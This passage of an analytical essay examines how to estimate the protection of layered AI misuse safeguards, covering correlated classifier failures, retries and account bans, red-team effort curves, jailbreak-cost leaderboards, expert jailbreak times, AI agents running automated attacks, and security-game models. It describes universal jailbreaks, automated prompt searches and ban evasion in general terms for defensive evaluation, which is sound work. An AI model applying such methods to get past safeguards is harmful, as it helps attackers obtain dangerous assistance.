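Engineers use the same formula for physical safety barriers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, uses it to show that as the layers' independent failure rates fall, even a small common cause of failure comes to account for most of the remaining risk. The paper suggests building protection channels that rely on different physical measurements, technologies or power sources. Similarly, AI safeguards might combine a classifier that reads text with a check on payment details, because disguising the text would not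 affect the payment check.

### Formulas that use a correlation

Patil handles dependence differently, with a number ρ (rho) that runs from zero for independent layers to one for completely correlated ones:

(product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ.

With ρ = 0.5 and three layers that each miss 10%, this gives √0.001 × √0.1 = 1%.

All three layers are equally bad in this example, so it doesn't matter which one is "worst". Patil doesn't define "worst" where the formula appears. It most naturally means the layer that lets the most attacks through, but then the formula can exceed the ceiling when the layers differ. In Patil's own example, the weakest layer misses 30% of attacks and the strictest misses 5%. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 30%, but the true figure can't be above 5%.

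Patil's published results don't follow from the formula either. The paper reports 3.5% for ρ = 0.5, but the formula gives about 1.2% if the worst layer is taken to be the weakest one, and only 2.1% even if the worst layer stopped nothing. For ρ = 0.7 the paper reports 8.2%, which is above the 5% ceiling. Both errors make the system look less safe than the formula does, but the numbers still shouldn't be reused.

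Patil calls the formula a "heuristic interpolation" and says the estimates need empirical validation. It is an assumed curve between two extremes, and nobody derived it from how safeguards fail. In particular, its ρ is different from the ordinary correlation that a tester would calculate from a table of results. For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an exact formula exists, which both Eslamimehr and Alotaibi and Ahmed give:

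P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' misses. Two layers that each miss 10%, with *r* = 0.5, jointly miss 5.5% of attacks. Patil's formula with ρ = 0.5 gives 3.2%.

For three layers, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine the chance of passing all three. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, that chance could be anything from 1% to 5.5%, depending on how the failures overlap. Patil's 1% would then be the most optimistic value possible.

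The table compares the assumptions for layers that each have a 10% miss rate. In the common-cause row, 10% is the miss rate when the common cause is absent.

| Assumption | Chance of passing three layers | Chance of passing four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Patil's interpolation, ρ = 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% |
| One attack in ten is hard | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Common cause, γ = 2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
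| Perfectly correlated failures | 10% | 10% |

The middle three rows are fairly close for three layers but differ in how much a fourth would help. A provider that fits one of these models to a test of its current safeguards may therefore predict its current risk well but misjudge the benefit of adding another.

### Do real safeguards share their failures?

Patil argues that layers from different fields should seldom fail together, because they use different information. In *CivicShield*, for example, one layer matches known patterns in the text, while another tracks where a whole conversation is heading. But Patil concedes that three of the layers depend on understanding language, so an attack that convincingly imitates an ordinary conversation may get past all three.

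Dung and Mai are more pessimistic. They checked seven techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in the model's capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned. Three techniques that are easy to adopt share almost all of their failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai attribute this to the three techniques relying on the same standard way of training models. They found much less overlap between a scheme in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge and methods that edit a model's internal representations.

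This theoretical exercise, which its authors call exploratory, concerned models with bad goals rather than users with bad intentions. Two techniques can also share a failure mode without their failures being highly correlated, because the condition they are both vulnerable to may almost never arise, or may defeat each of them only occasionally.

Measurements are scarce, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports some for checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The others, called "judges", were language models that read the proposed action. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and the measured rate was 1.3%. For two judges that each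 missed 10.5%, independence would give a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of attacks. When sending an action to a human counts as a miss, any two judges are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and all four to 1.65. The rules plus one judge are equivalent to about two. Using judges from different companies made little difference, so buying a second classifier from another vendor may not diversify a stack much.

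A layer's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how much protection it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But all four judges already blocked nearly every action it newly caught, and it stopped nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

These results don't justify multiplying the miss rates of rules and judges in general. There were only seven joint misses, and Yang's formal test couldn't establish that the two kinds of check are independent. The rules also missed 53% of a separate set of actions, most of which they weren't written to catch. Finally, nobody in these tests was adapting to the checks, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

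Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers. For each of 100 harmful requests, their main attack program searched separately for a prompt that would beat each safeguard. They then checked whether the same requests succeeded against different safeguards. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs that included a separate guard model, which blocked almost everything. Two runs of the attack against a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the agreement between safeguards therefore arises because some requests are easier to get answered, and it is not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

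The comparison shows whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goals against each of two safeguards. It doesn't show whether one prompt would get past both, because the program wrote a new prompt for each. It also doesn't give the success rate against the assembled system, so Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked that system directly. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, estimates from separate tests of the safeguards were lower than the measured success rate. The estimated rate of wrongful refusals was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

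Only two of the seven safeguards measurably reduced attack success on the main model. The guard model cut it from 74% to 3%, and another safeguard cut it to 65%. Most of the system's protection therefore came from the guard model, which was several times weaker against a second attack program, letting through 19% of attacks.

Neither study tested a commercial provider's live safeguards. A provider could make the same calculation from its own red-team records if they include every layer's result for every attack.

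### The arithmetic of retries

An attacker seldom stops after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and needs about 2,300 tries for a 90% chance. If *p* is 2.1%, as in the common-cause example, 33 tries are enough for a 50% chance.

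Retries are seldom independent. The same person is usually asking for the same thing, with the same skills and a few ways of disguising the request, so whatever blocked the first try is likely to block the next. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a method that works 1% of the time and the other nine have methods that never work. The average success rate is 0.1% per try. After 1,000 tries each, almost every attacker with a working method has succeeded and nobody else has, so an attacker picked at random has about a 10% chance of success. If every attacker instead had an independent 0.1% chance on each try, that figure would be 63%.

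The expected number of successes is one per attacker in both cases, but here a few people have about ten each. The number of people who ever succeed matters more for a harm that takes only one good answer, such as a working exploit, while the total number of successes matters more when each answer does separate damage, as with fraudulent messages.

The experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed gives some idea of how strong this dependence can be. In their statistical model, the request itself accounts for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. Against the unprotected model, a run of the attack succeeded 74% of the time, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. Together, these figures imply that after one failed run, a second run on the same request succeeded only about 28% of the time, even though each run was a long search through many prompts.

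Sending the same prompt again usually adds less to the attacker's chance of success. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with random sampling turned off, only 6.3% of the responses changed. Commercial models normally sample at random, so a repeated prompt has a better chance with them than it did in this test. But a classifier that blocked the text once will probably block it again.

An attacker who learns from each failure and improves the prompt has a rising chance of success, and one who can tell which layer blocked a request may be able to beat the layers one at a time. A red team's success rate per try is therefore safest to apply to about as many tries as the team made. Extrapolating from 50 tries to 5,000 requires an assumption about how quickly attackers run out of ideas or find better ones.

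### Adding account bans

Bans limit how many tries an attacker gets from each account. Suppose the safeguards flag 20% of an attacker's tries, and the provider closes the account at the third flag. A flag comes every five tries on average, so an account lasts about 15 tries. If 0.1% of tries succeed, the attacker needs an average of 1,000 tries per success, which takes about 67 accounts (1,000 ÷ 15).

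The average of 15 tries per account hides wide variation. If flags are independent, about 6% of accounts close within five tries and about 4% last longer than 30. The figure of 67 accounts depends heavily on the success rate, and therefore on the correlation between layers discussed above. At a success rate of 2.1% per try, an attacker needs about 48 tries per success, or just over three accounts.

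Closing accounts at the first flag would raise the number of accounts an attacker needs from 67 to 200, but it would also close honest users' accounts sooner. If the safeguards wrongly flag 1% of an honest user's requests, that user gets a first flag after 100 requests on average and a third after 300, which a programmer might send in a week. Any rule that counts flags forever eventually bans nearly all regular customers, so a provider has to let flags expire or have someone check them. However, expiry also lets an attacker stop using an account that has two flags and return to it after they expire.

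It also matters whether the provider counts violations by session or by account. Patil proposes restricting or ending a session after a set number of violations. Opening a new session is free, so this limit does little unless the count carries over between sessions on the same account. If the provider can also link accounts through a shared payment card or device, one ban can close many of them, and 67 accounts may be much harder to keep open than 67 separate sign-ups would suggest. The time and money this takes would have to be measured.

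The calculation assumes that the flag rate stays at 20% whatever the attacker does. But if the flags come from the same detectors that block requests, a disguise that gets past all of them also produces no flags. Multiplying the chance of passing the classifiers by a separate chance of avoiding a ban would then count the same protection twice. Someone with such a universal jailbreak might need only one account, and the provider would have to find that person through something other than the text, such as payment records or a victim's report.

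## Measuring the effort an attack takes

To estimate how hard the safeguards are to evade, an evaluator has to record how much effort attackers put in, including effort that didn't produce a successful attack. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues contains a detailed plan for doing this but no red-team results.

### From harmful requests to a cost curve

The evaluation starts from the experts' list of harmful requests, which should cover every stage of the path to harm in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can replace them with safer ones, but must then show that the safeguards refuse the replacements just as thoroughly. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the list, so that it can't tune the classifiers to those particular requests.

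Red teamers then try to get the information needed to answer each request. They can word a request however they like, split it into parts and combine pieces of several answers. They submit what they have collected, and a grader scores it from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. A jailbreak that makes the model answer badly therefore gets a low grade. Once the grade is high enough, the red teamer moves on to another request.

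Each tester's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. In an invented example, three testers work on the same ten requests. Tester A spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then needs half an hour per answer. Tester B never finds one and instead spends eight hours inventing a new disguise for each request. Tester C gets a first answer after 40 hours and stops after 100 hours with only two answers.

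These hours don't yet include the time lost to account bans. Clymer and colleagues use a separate test to measure how long it takes to replace a banned account, then add that time for each ban. If testers kept losing their accounts during the main test, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. The developer needs to run the ban test only once for a given set of identity checks.

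Suppose a replacement account takes six hours. Tester A would have lost two accounts while searching for the jailbreak and none afterwards. Tester B would have lost one account per request, and tester C two before the first answer and five in total. The adjusted times are:

| Tester | Hours to 1 answer | Hours to 5 answers | Hours to 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42.5 | 44.5 | 47 |
| B | 14 | 70 | 140 |
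| C | 52 | More than 130 | More than 130 |

B is fastest for an attacker who needs one answer, but A is by far the fastest for an attacker who needs ten. A single figure for "hours to jailbreak" would hide this difference.

The developer then combines the curves into a distribution of the time an attacker would need for any number of requests. C had not got the fifth answer after 130 hours, so the correct entry is "more than 130 hours", which statistical methods for survival data can handle. Entering exactly 130 hours would make the safeguards look weaker than they are, and leaving C out would make them look weaker still. Averaging the three testers' times would also be misleading if A might publish the jailbreak, since anyone who copied it could skip the 30 hours of searching.

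To estimate the effort needed to get 50 answers from a test with ten requests, the developer has to extend the curves. At half an hour per answer, A would need only 67 hours if the jailbreak kept working, but the developer in the example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. A tester can fulfil the whole list within a day, before any update, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day, and the jailbreak may stop working overnight. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the test system update after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the updates properly, the developer can make several variations of each one it finds, give them to different testers and measure how long each variation keeps working.

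### What makes a red team a good stand-in

A red team is fair if it does about as well as the attackers covered by the safety claim, and conservative if it does better, so that its results overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues want a conservative team, and most of their design choices follow from that.

The contractors need to be varied as well as skilled, because ten experts who favour the same kind of attack may all miss the same weakness. Clymer and colleagues add a public bounty programme partly for this reason.

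Testers also need a reason to succeed. An employee who owns shares in the developer may not want to find a flaw that delays a launch, so the contractors hold no equity. They get a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty hunters get paid only for requests they fulfil. The developer also removes contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated, but this could also remove someone whose unusual approach needs more time. Bounties reveal successes, but organisers can't use them to plot success against effort unless they also log the hours of people who found nothing.

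Red-team testers should know at least as much as attackers will. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the testers need that description beforehand. They also get the same outside tools and budget as the novice that the safety case covers.

Testers may take the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. This usually overstates the risk, because a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. The developer can make the test more realistic without losing the safety margin by sorting the requests by stage and scoring each tester on the stage with the fewest fulfilled requests.

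Finally, the developer must not train its safeguards on the red team's attacks and then test them with the same team. The classifiers might detect attacks in that team's style but miss attacks by other people. Clymer and colleagues make an exception for the routine updates that block newly discovered jailbreaks, because the deployed system gets those updates too.

### How to read a failed search

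Suppose a red team works for 3,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If discoveries occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which an empty search would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−3,000*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.001 per hour.

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the bound is three divided by the hours worked, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

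An upper bound of one discovery per thousand hours could still allow many discoveries after release, because outsiders may spend much more time on the model than the red team did. At that rate, 10,000 hours of outside effort would produce ten discoveries on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to 0.1 expected discoveries in 10,000 outside hours, the red team would have to search for 300,000 hours and find nothing.

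Shorter tests rule out only high discovery rates. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 without getting a complete exploit from that model alone. At 95% confidence, that result excludes only rates above about one discovery every 25 hours.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally productive, whoever works it. Suppose a few people have the right background to find a jailbreak within ten hours, and everyone else would never find one. If the 3,000 hours came from 30 testers working 100 hours each, the test is a sample of only 30 people. Even if 9.5% of people had that background, the test would have a 5% chance of finding nothing. If 1,000 outsiders drawn from the same population then spent ten hours each, 95 of them could succeed, rather than the ten estimated for the same 10,000 hours. Hiring unusually skilled testers biases the estimate upward, because an hour of their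 time is more productive than an hour of an average outsider's.

The rate can also change over time. Testers try their best ideas first, so their last thousand hours may be less productive than their first. An outside researcher may publish a new kind of attack that makes everyone's next hour more productive than any of the 3,000. If the developer replaced a classifier halfway through the test, only the last 1,500 hours apply fully to the current version, and the bound based on them doubles to 0.002 per hour.

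A failed search for an attack is more informative when the evaluator reports how many people took part, how long each worked, which methods they tried and which version of the system they attacked.

### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort by the cost of running an automated search instead of by expert hours. To build it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500.

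Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

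| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search | Estimated cost of a first one, by domain (excluding biology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |

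The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. It is low partly because it spreads the spending over dozens of jailbreaks, some of them near copies of each other, when an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding a first one:

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success × a correction for near copies.

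The assumed attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker tests the surviving combinations on another 95 requests, for a total of 103, enough to be fairly sure that they work at least 75% of the time. In an invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations survive the first check, and one in a hundred is a universal jailbreak. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs about 88 cents, and spends about $88 per success. If near copies double the number of combinations the attacker must test, the cost per success rises to $175. With the same doubling, an attacker who skipped the quick check would make 103 attempts per combination and spend $1,030 per success.

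The estimated cost of an attack varies considerably with the measure used. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for a first jailbreak with the quick check and $954 without it. The ranking of the models, however, stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the number of requests, the success threshold and the other settings.

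The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models comes from the rule of three. Because the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues put three successes into the formula instead of zero. Strictly, this gives a lower bound on the average cost of this kind of search. Even if the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420. There could also be many undiscovered jailbreaks. A random sample of 1,000 combinations with no successes is compatible with 0.3% of all combinations working, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million. The 500 expert choices also failed, which makes a number that high less plausible.

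Biology is missing from the last column because the search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so each has the same lower bound of $14,200. FAR.AI's announcement says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but that is inconsistent with the technical report's figure for universal jailbreaks in biology.

Grading errors may account for part of the biology result. Automated graders classified each answer as harmful or not, and Timm and colleagues checked 600 of these classifications against human judgements. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks, but they missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the harmful answers from every biology jailbreak, even one that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. But the miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because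 a uniform rate of 27%, the average for explosives, would limit a perfect jailbreak to 73%, and many combinations passed the threshold there. The more effective jailbreaks probably produce fuller answers, which the graders recognise more easily.

The prices cover only the use of the target model, not the cost of building FAR.AI's tools. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate enough to use. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, although they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

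### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts can adapt to whatever the system does, so these tests cover attacks that the leaderboard leaves out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Experts needed ten minutes to get the first model to answer requests related to biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the second. The jailbreaks for the two models worked about equally well. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

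Each of these times describes one search, so it only roughly indicates the average. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, a single success after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about two hours to about 280. By the same reasoning, the fortyfold ratio alone would barely rule out the possibility that the two models are equally strong. Better evidence of progress is that the experts used an already public weakness on the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to do the same.

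The times also depend heavily on the subject. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated on biology, where there are fewer harmless requests to avoid blocking, and some monitoring programs cover only that subject. A time measured in biology therefore can't be used as an estimate of the effort needed to evade safeguards in cybersecurity or fraud. Davies also reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Users can switch off any separate classifier on a model they run themselves.

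AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards, so a provider can't use the time an attack took on an older model to predict the time for its successor.

AISI and FAR.AI both tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card for the model, *GPT-5.5*, calls its safeguards the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 combinations on the same model and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

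There are at least two explanations. The updates OpenAI made to the safeguards after AISI's test may have worked, although AISI couldn't verify the final version. Or the model may resist fixed combinations of known techniques but not a person who adapts. In that case, the leaderboard's bound of $14,200 for similar models would greatly overstate the cost to a skilled attacker, since six hours of an expert's time normally costs much less. A new test by AISI's experts on the updated system could help distinguish the two explanations.

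### When the attacker is an AI agent

Expert hours become a poor measure of effort once software does the searching. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's testers responding to a refusal by running a custom algorithm that sends the model thousands of automated prompts until it complies. The expert hours for that attack would be the time people spent writing and supervising the program, but someone with a copy could repeat the search with hardly any work of their own. An evaluator would therefore do better to record the number of queries and the money spent.

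An AI agent can go further than a fixed program by reading each refusal, forming a theory of what caused it and trying something else. Timm and colleagues left this kind of adaptive attack out of the leaderboard because running it for every combination and request would have been too expensive. An attacker may be able to afford it, with only one model to beat and perhaps one domain of interest.

Agents can also search in parallel. Suppose an agent finds a universal jailbreak on average once in 1,000 hours and costs $2 an hour to run. One agent would take about six weeks and cost $2,000. A hundred agents searching independently would take ten hours and also cost about $2,000 in total. Clymer and colleagues assume that a misuse attempt lasts more than two weeks and that the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. A parallel search uses up much less of that time than a single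 agent would.

A hundred copies of the same agent are unlikely to search independently, because they have the same training and will tend to start with the same ideas. The speed-up may therefore be well below a hundredfold. But agents that share what they learn could do better than a hundred isolated searches. An evaluator can measure the speed-up by running one, ten and a hundred agents with the same total budget and comparing the results.

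A novice can't use $30,000 to gain the skill for seven hours of expert jailbreaking, but can spend it on an agent's queries. The $14,200 bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less than half of that budget, so FAR.AI's failed search doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford a jailbreak. A red team that represents novices should therefore include agents with $30,000 budgets. It would also need to change rules designed for people, such as the limit of one graded submission every five minutes, which could slow an agent far more than a person.

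Replacing banned accounts may become the largest expense in an automated attack. In the earlier example of bans, an account lasted about 15 tries, so a search of 10,000 queries would use up about 667 accounts. The queries would cost $500 at 5 cents each, and the accounts would cost about $13,300 if each replacement cost $20. The separate test of bans would then have to measure both the price of accounts bought in bulk and the hours one person needs to open a new account.

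## Modelling an attacker who always chooses best

To predict whether anyone will attempt an attack, and by which route, a provider needs a rule for how attackers choose as well as an estimate of the resources each attack requires. The simplest rule is best response, in which the attacker always takes the option with the highest expected payoff, which may be not to attack.

### The security game

Researchers often build this rule into a *Stackelberg security game*, which models a defender who has more places to protect than guards. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) starts from a list of targets and a limited number of resources, such as patrols. The defender commits to a way of assigning the resources, and the attacker observes this and picks a target. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if it is attacked while covered and one if it is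 attacked while uncovered.

The defender can randomise, so that the attacker learns the probabilities but not where the guards will be on the day. If the defender covers a target with probability *x*, the attacker's expected payoff there is

*x* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *x*) × (payoff if uncovered).

Suppose an airport has one dog team and two terminals. An attacker gains 6 at terminal A or 3 at terminal B if the dogs are elsewhere, and loses 3 if caught at either. A successful attack costs the airport 10 at A and 4 at B. If the team always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and the airport loses 4. If the team is at A on a random 60% of days and at B on the rest, the attacker's expected gain is 0.6 at either terminal.

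The usual solution, called a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender would prefer. Here that is B, and the airport's expected loss is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The airport could get almost the same result without this assumption by moving the dogs to A slightly more often, which would make B strictly better for the attacker and barely raise the expected loss.

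The defender can sometimes change the payoffs as well as the coverage, for example by setting penalties. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) explores this possibility. If the airport's attacker loses 6 instead of 3 when caught, the same 60/40 schedule gives an expected payoff of −1.2 at A and −0.6 at B, so an attacker who is free to stay at home will do so.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to place checkpoints and dog teams, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used them to assign marshals to flights. In *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), Sinha, Fang and colleagues, some of whom helped build these systems, count them among the most successful real-world applications of game theory.

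### Translating the game to a deployed model

| Security game | Airport | Deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Terminal | A route to harmful help, such as the public model or a vetted customer's account |
| Limited resource | Dog team | Analysts' hours, engineering time, and the number of honest users the provider is willing to block |
| Coverage | Chance that the dogs are there | Chance that the safeguards stop an attack by this route |
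| Commitment | Patrol schedule | Configuration |
| Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Gain from the attack | Value of the harmful help, minus the evasion cost |
| Attacker's payoff if covered | Arrest | Wasted time and money, and perhaps a lost account |
| Defender's payoffs | Damage, or a foiled attack | Harm from misuse, or the cost of handling a stopped attempt |

Even this rough version shows a risk of improving one layer at a time. Suppose harmful help is worth $50,000 to an attacker. Beating the public model's classifiers costs $6,000 and works 20% of the time, for an expected profit of $4,000. Passing as a vetted customer costs $12,000 and works 30% of the time, for an expected profit of $3,000. The attacker therefore attacks the classifiers.

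Now the provider improves the classifiers until they let this attacker through only 10% of the time. Attacking them would lose the attacker $1,000 on average, so the attacker switches to the vetting process, and the chance of a successful attack rises from 20% to 30%. A test of the classifiers alone would still show a clear improvement. To make the attacker give up, the provider also has to reduce the attacker's success rate against the vetting process to below 24%.

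The comparison between patrols and AI safeguards is inexact in several places. A patrol schedule is random, so nobody can know where the dogs will be, but a classifier that blocks 90% of attacks usually treats the same prompt the same way each time. An attacker who has found a prompt among the other 10% can therefore reuse it with almost no chance of the classifier blocking it. Providers can randomise other things, such as which accounts their analysts review each day.

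Korzhyk and colleagues also assume that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. This isn't guaranteed for AI safeguards. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents that act as control-room operators, switching on a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

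The attacker in the standard game strikes once, whereas someone attacking an AI model may try thousands of times. Several of Korzhyk and colleagues' results no longer hold when the attacker can hit more than one target. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) studies a sequential version in which the attacker keeps striking and the defender moves its resources after each strike. The defender in that version destroys every drone it catches, but a banned customer of an AI service can open another account.

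Prompts also do not form a short list of targets. In *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), the attacker sees the classifier and alters a prompt to evade it, with a penalty that grows at an increasing rate with the size of the change. The attacker's best response is to keep altering the prompt until the next change would add more to the penalty than to the gain.

The most serious difficulty is that the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs. The attacker only has to observe the defender's strategy, and may see much less of it than the game assumes.

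### A proposal for AI oversight

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three uses of security games in AI oversight but presents no experiments.

One use of the game is checking the human ratings that developers train models on, since a few dishonest raters can change how a model behaves. An auditor who can recheck only some of the ratings would choose them partly at random, so that dishonest raters can't predict which ones are safe to corrupt. Another use is dividing a limited number of evaluators among subjects such as coding, medicine and law, according to how much harm a failure in each could do. A third suggested use is deciding which AI model should handle which task, assuming that attackers will look for tasks given to weak models. This is the closest of the three to layered safeguards, although it concerns the choice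 of model and not the safeguards around it.

Kim and colleagues concede that the inputs are hard to get. To set payoffs for the ratings, an auditor would need to know how much each corrupted rating changes the finished model. Evaluators would need payoffs that reflect rare disasters as well as average error rates. Attacker models would have to come from limited data, such as jailbreak logs and red-team records. There is also no fixed list of the tasks people give a deployed model, and some failures appear late or only when several models interact, so the payoffs can shift quickly. Airports have a known number of terminals, so their success with these games is weak evidence that the games would work for AI.

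### A conversation as a game tree

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, apply the same idea within a single conversation, which they represent as a tree with a branch for each possible message. The model can accept a request, refuse it or redirect the user to something safer, and the attacker reads the response before choosing the next message. Every path ends in a jailbreak, a safe exchange or a block. A jailbreak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and both get zero otherwise.

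*Backward induction* solves the game by starting at the ends of the paths and working backwards. If the attacker has any message that leads to a jailbreak, the model's previous reply gets the value of a jailbreak, even if the reply was harmless in itself. Redirection can therefore be a mistake, even though it avoids a harmful answer now. It keeps the conversation going, where a refusal would end that branch, and a later question may exploit what the model has just said.

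The full tree is far too large to compute, so Han and Zhu examine only conversations close to the current one. Their payoffs also omit two penalties that matter when choosing a configuration. The attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails, and so never has a reason to give up. There is also no penalty for blocking an honest user, so refusing every request would be an optimal strategy for the defender.

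### A race to find a weakness

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) count the attacker's effort against its gains. Besides proving theorems about repeated repairs, they model a provider that invests in finding weaknesses early and in repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees how good the provider is at both, then decides how hard to search for them.

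Suppose a system has one undiscovered weakness. The attacker buys *a* units of search effort in advance at a price of *c* each, and each unit finds the weakness at a rate of *r* per day. The provider's own testers find it at a rate of *m* per day. If they find it first, they remove it and the attacker earns nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker earns *v* a day until the provider repairs it. The repair rate is μ (mu) per day, so a repair takes 1/μ days on average.

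When two searches run at constant rates, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate. The attacker's chance is therefore *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), and the expected profit is

(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

The profit from adding a little more effort is the derivative of this with respect to *a*:

(*v*/μ) × *rm*/(*ra* + *m*)² − *c*.

This falls as *a* grows, because extra effort is worth less to an attacker who is already likely to win. It is highest at *a* = 0, where it equals *vr*/(*m*μ) − *c*. If even the first bit of effort doesn't pay for itself, no larger amount will, and the best response is not to search. The attacker is therefore deterred when *vr*/(*m*μ) ≤ *c*, or

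*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

If the condition doesn't hold, the attacker adds effort until the derivative reaches zero. Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (√(*vrm*/(*c*μ)) − *m*)/*r*,

and putting this back into the attacker's chance of winning gives a probability of compromise of 1 − √(*m*μ*c*/(*vr*)).

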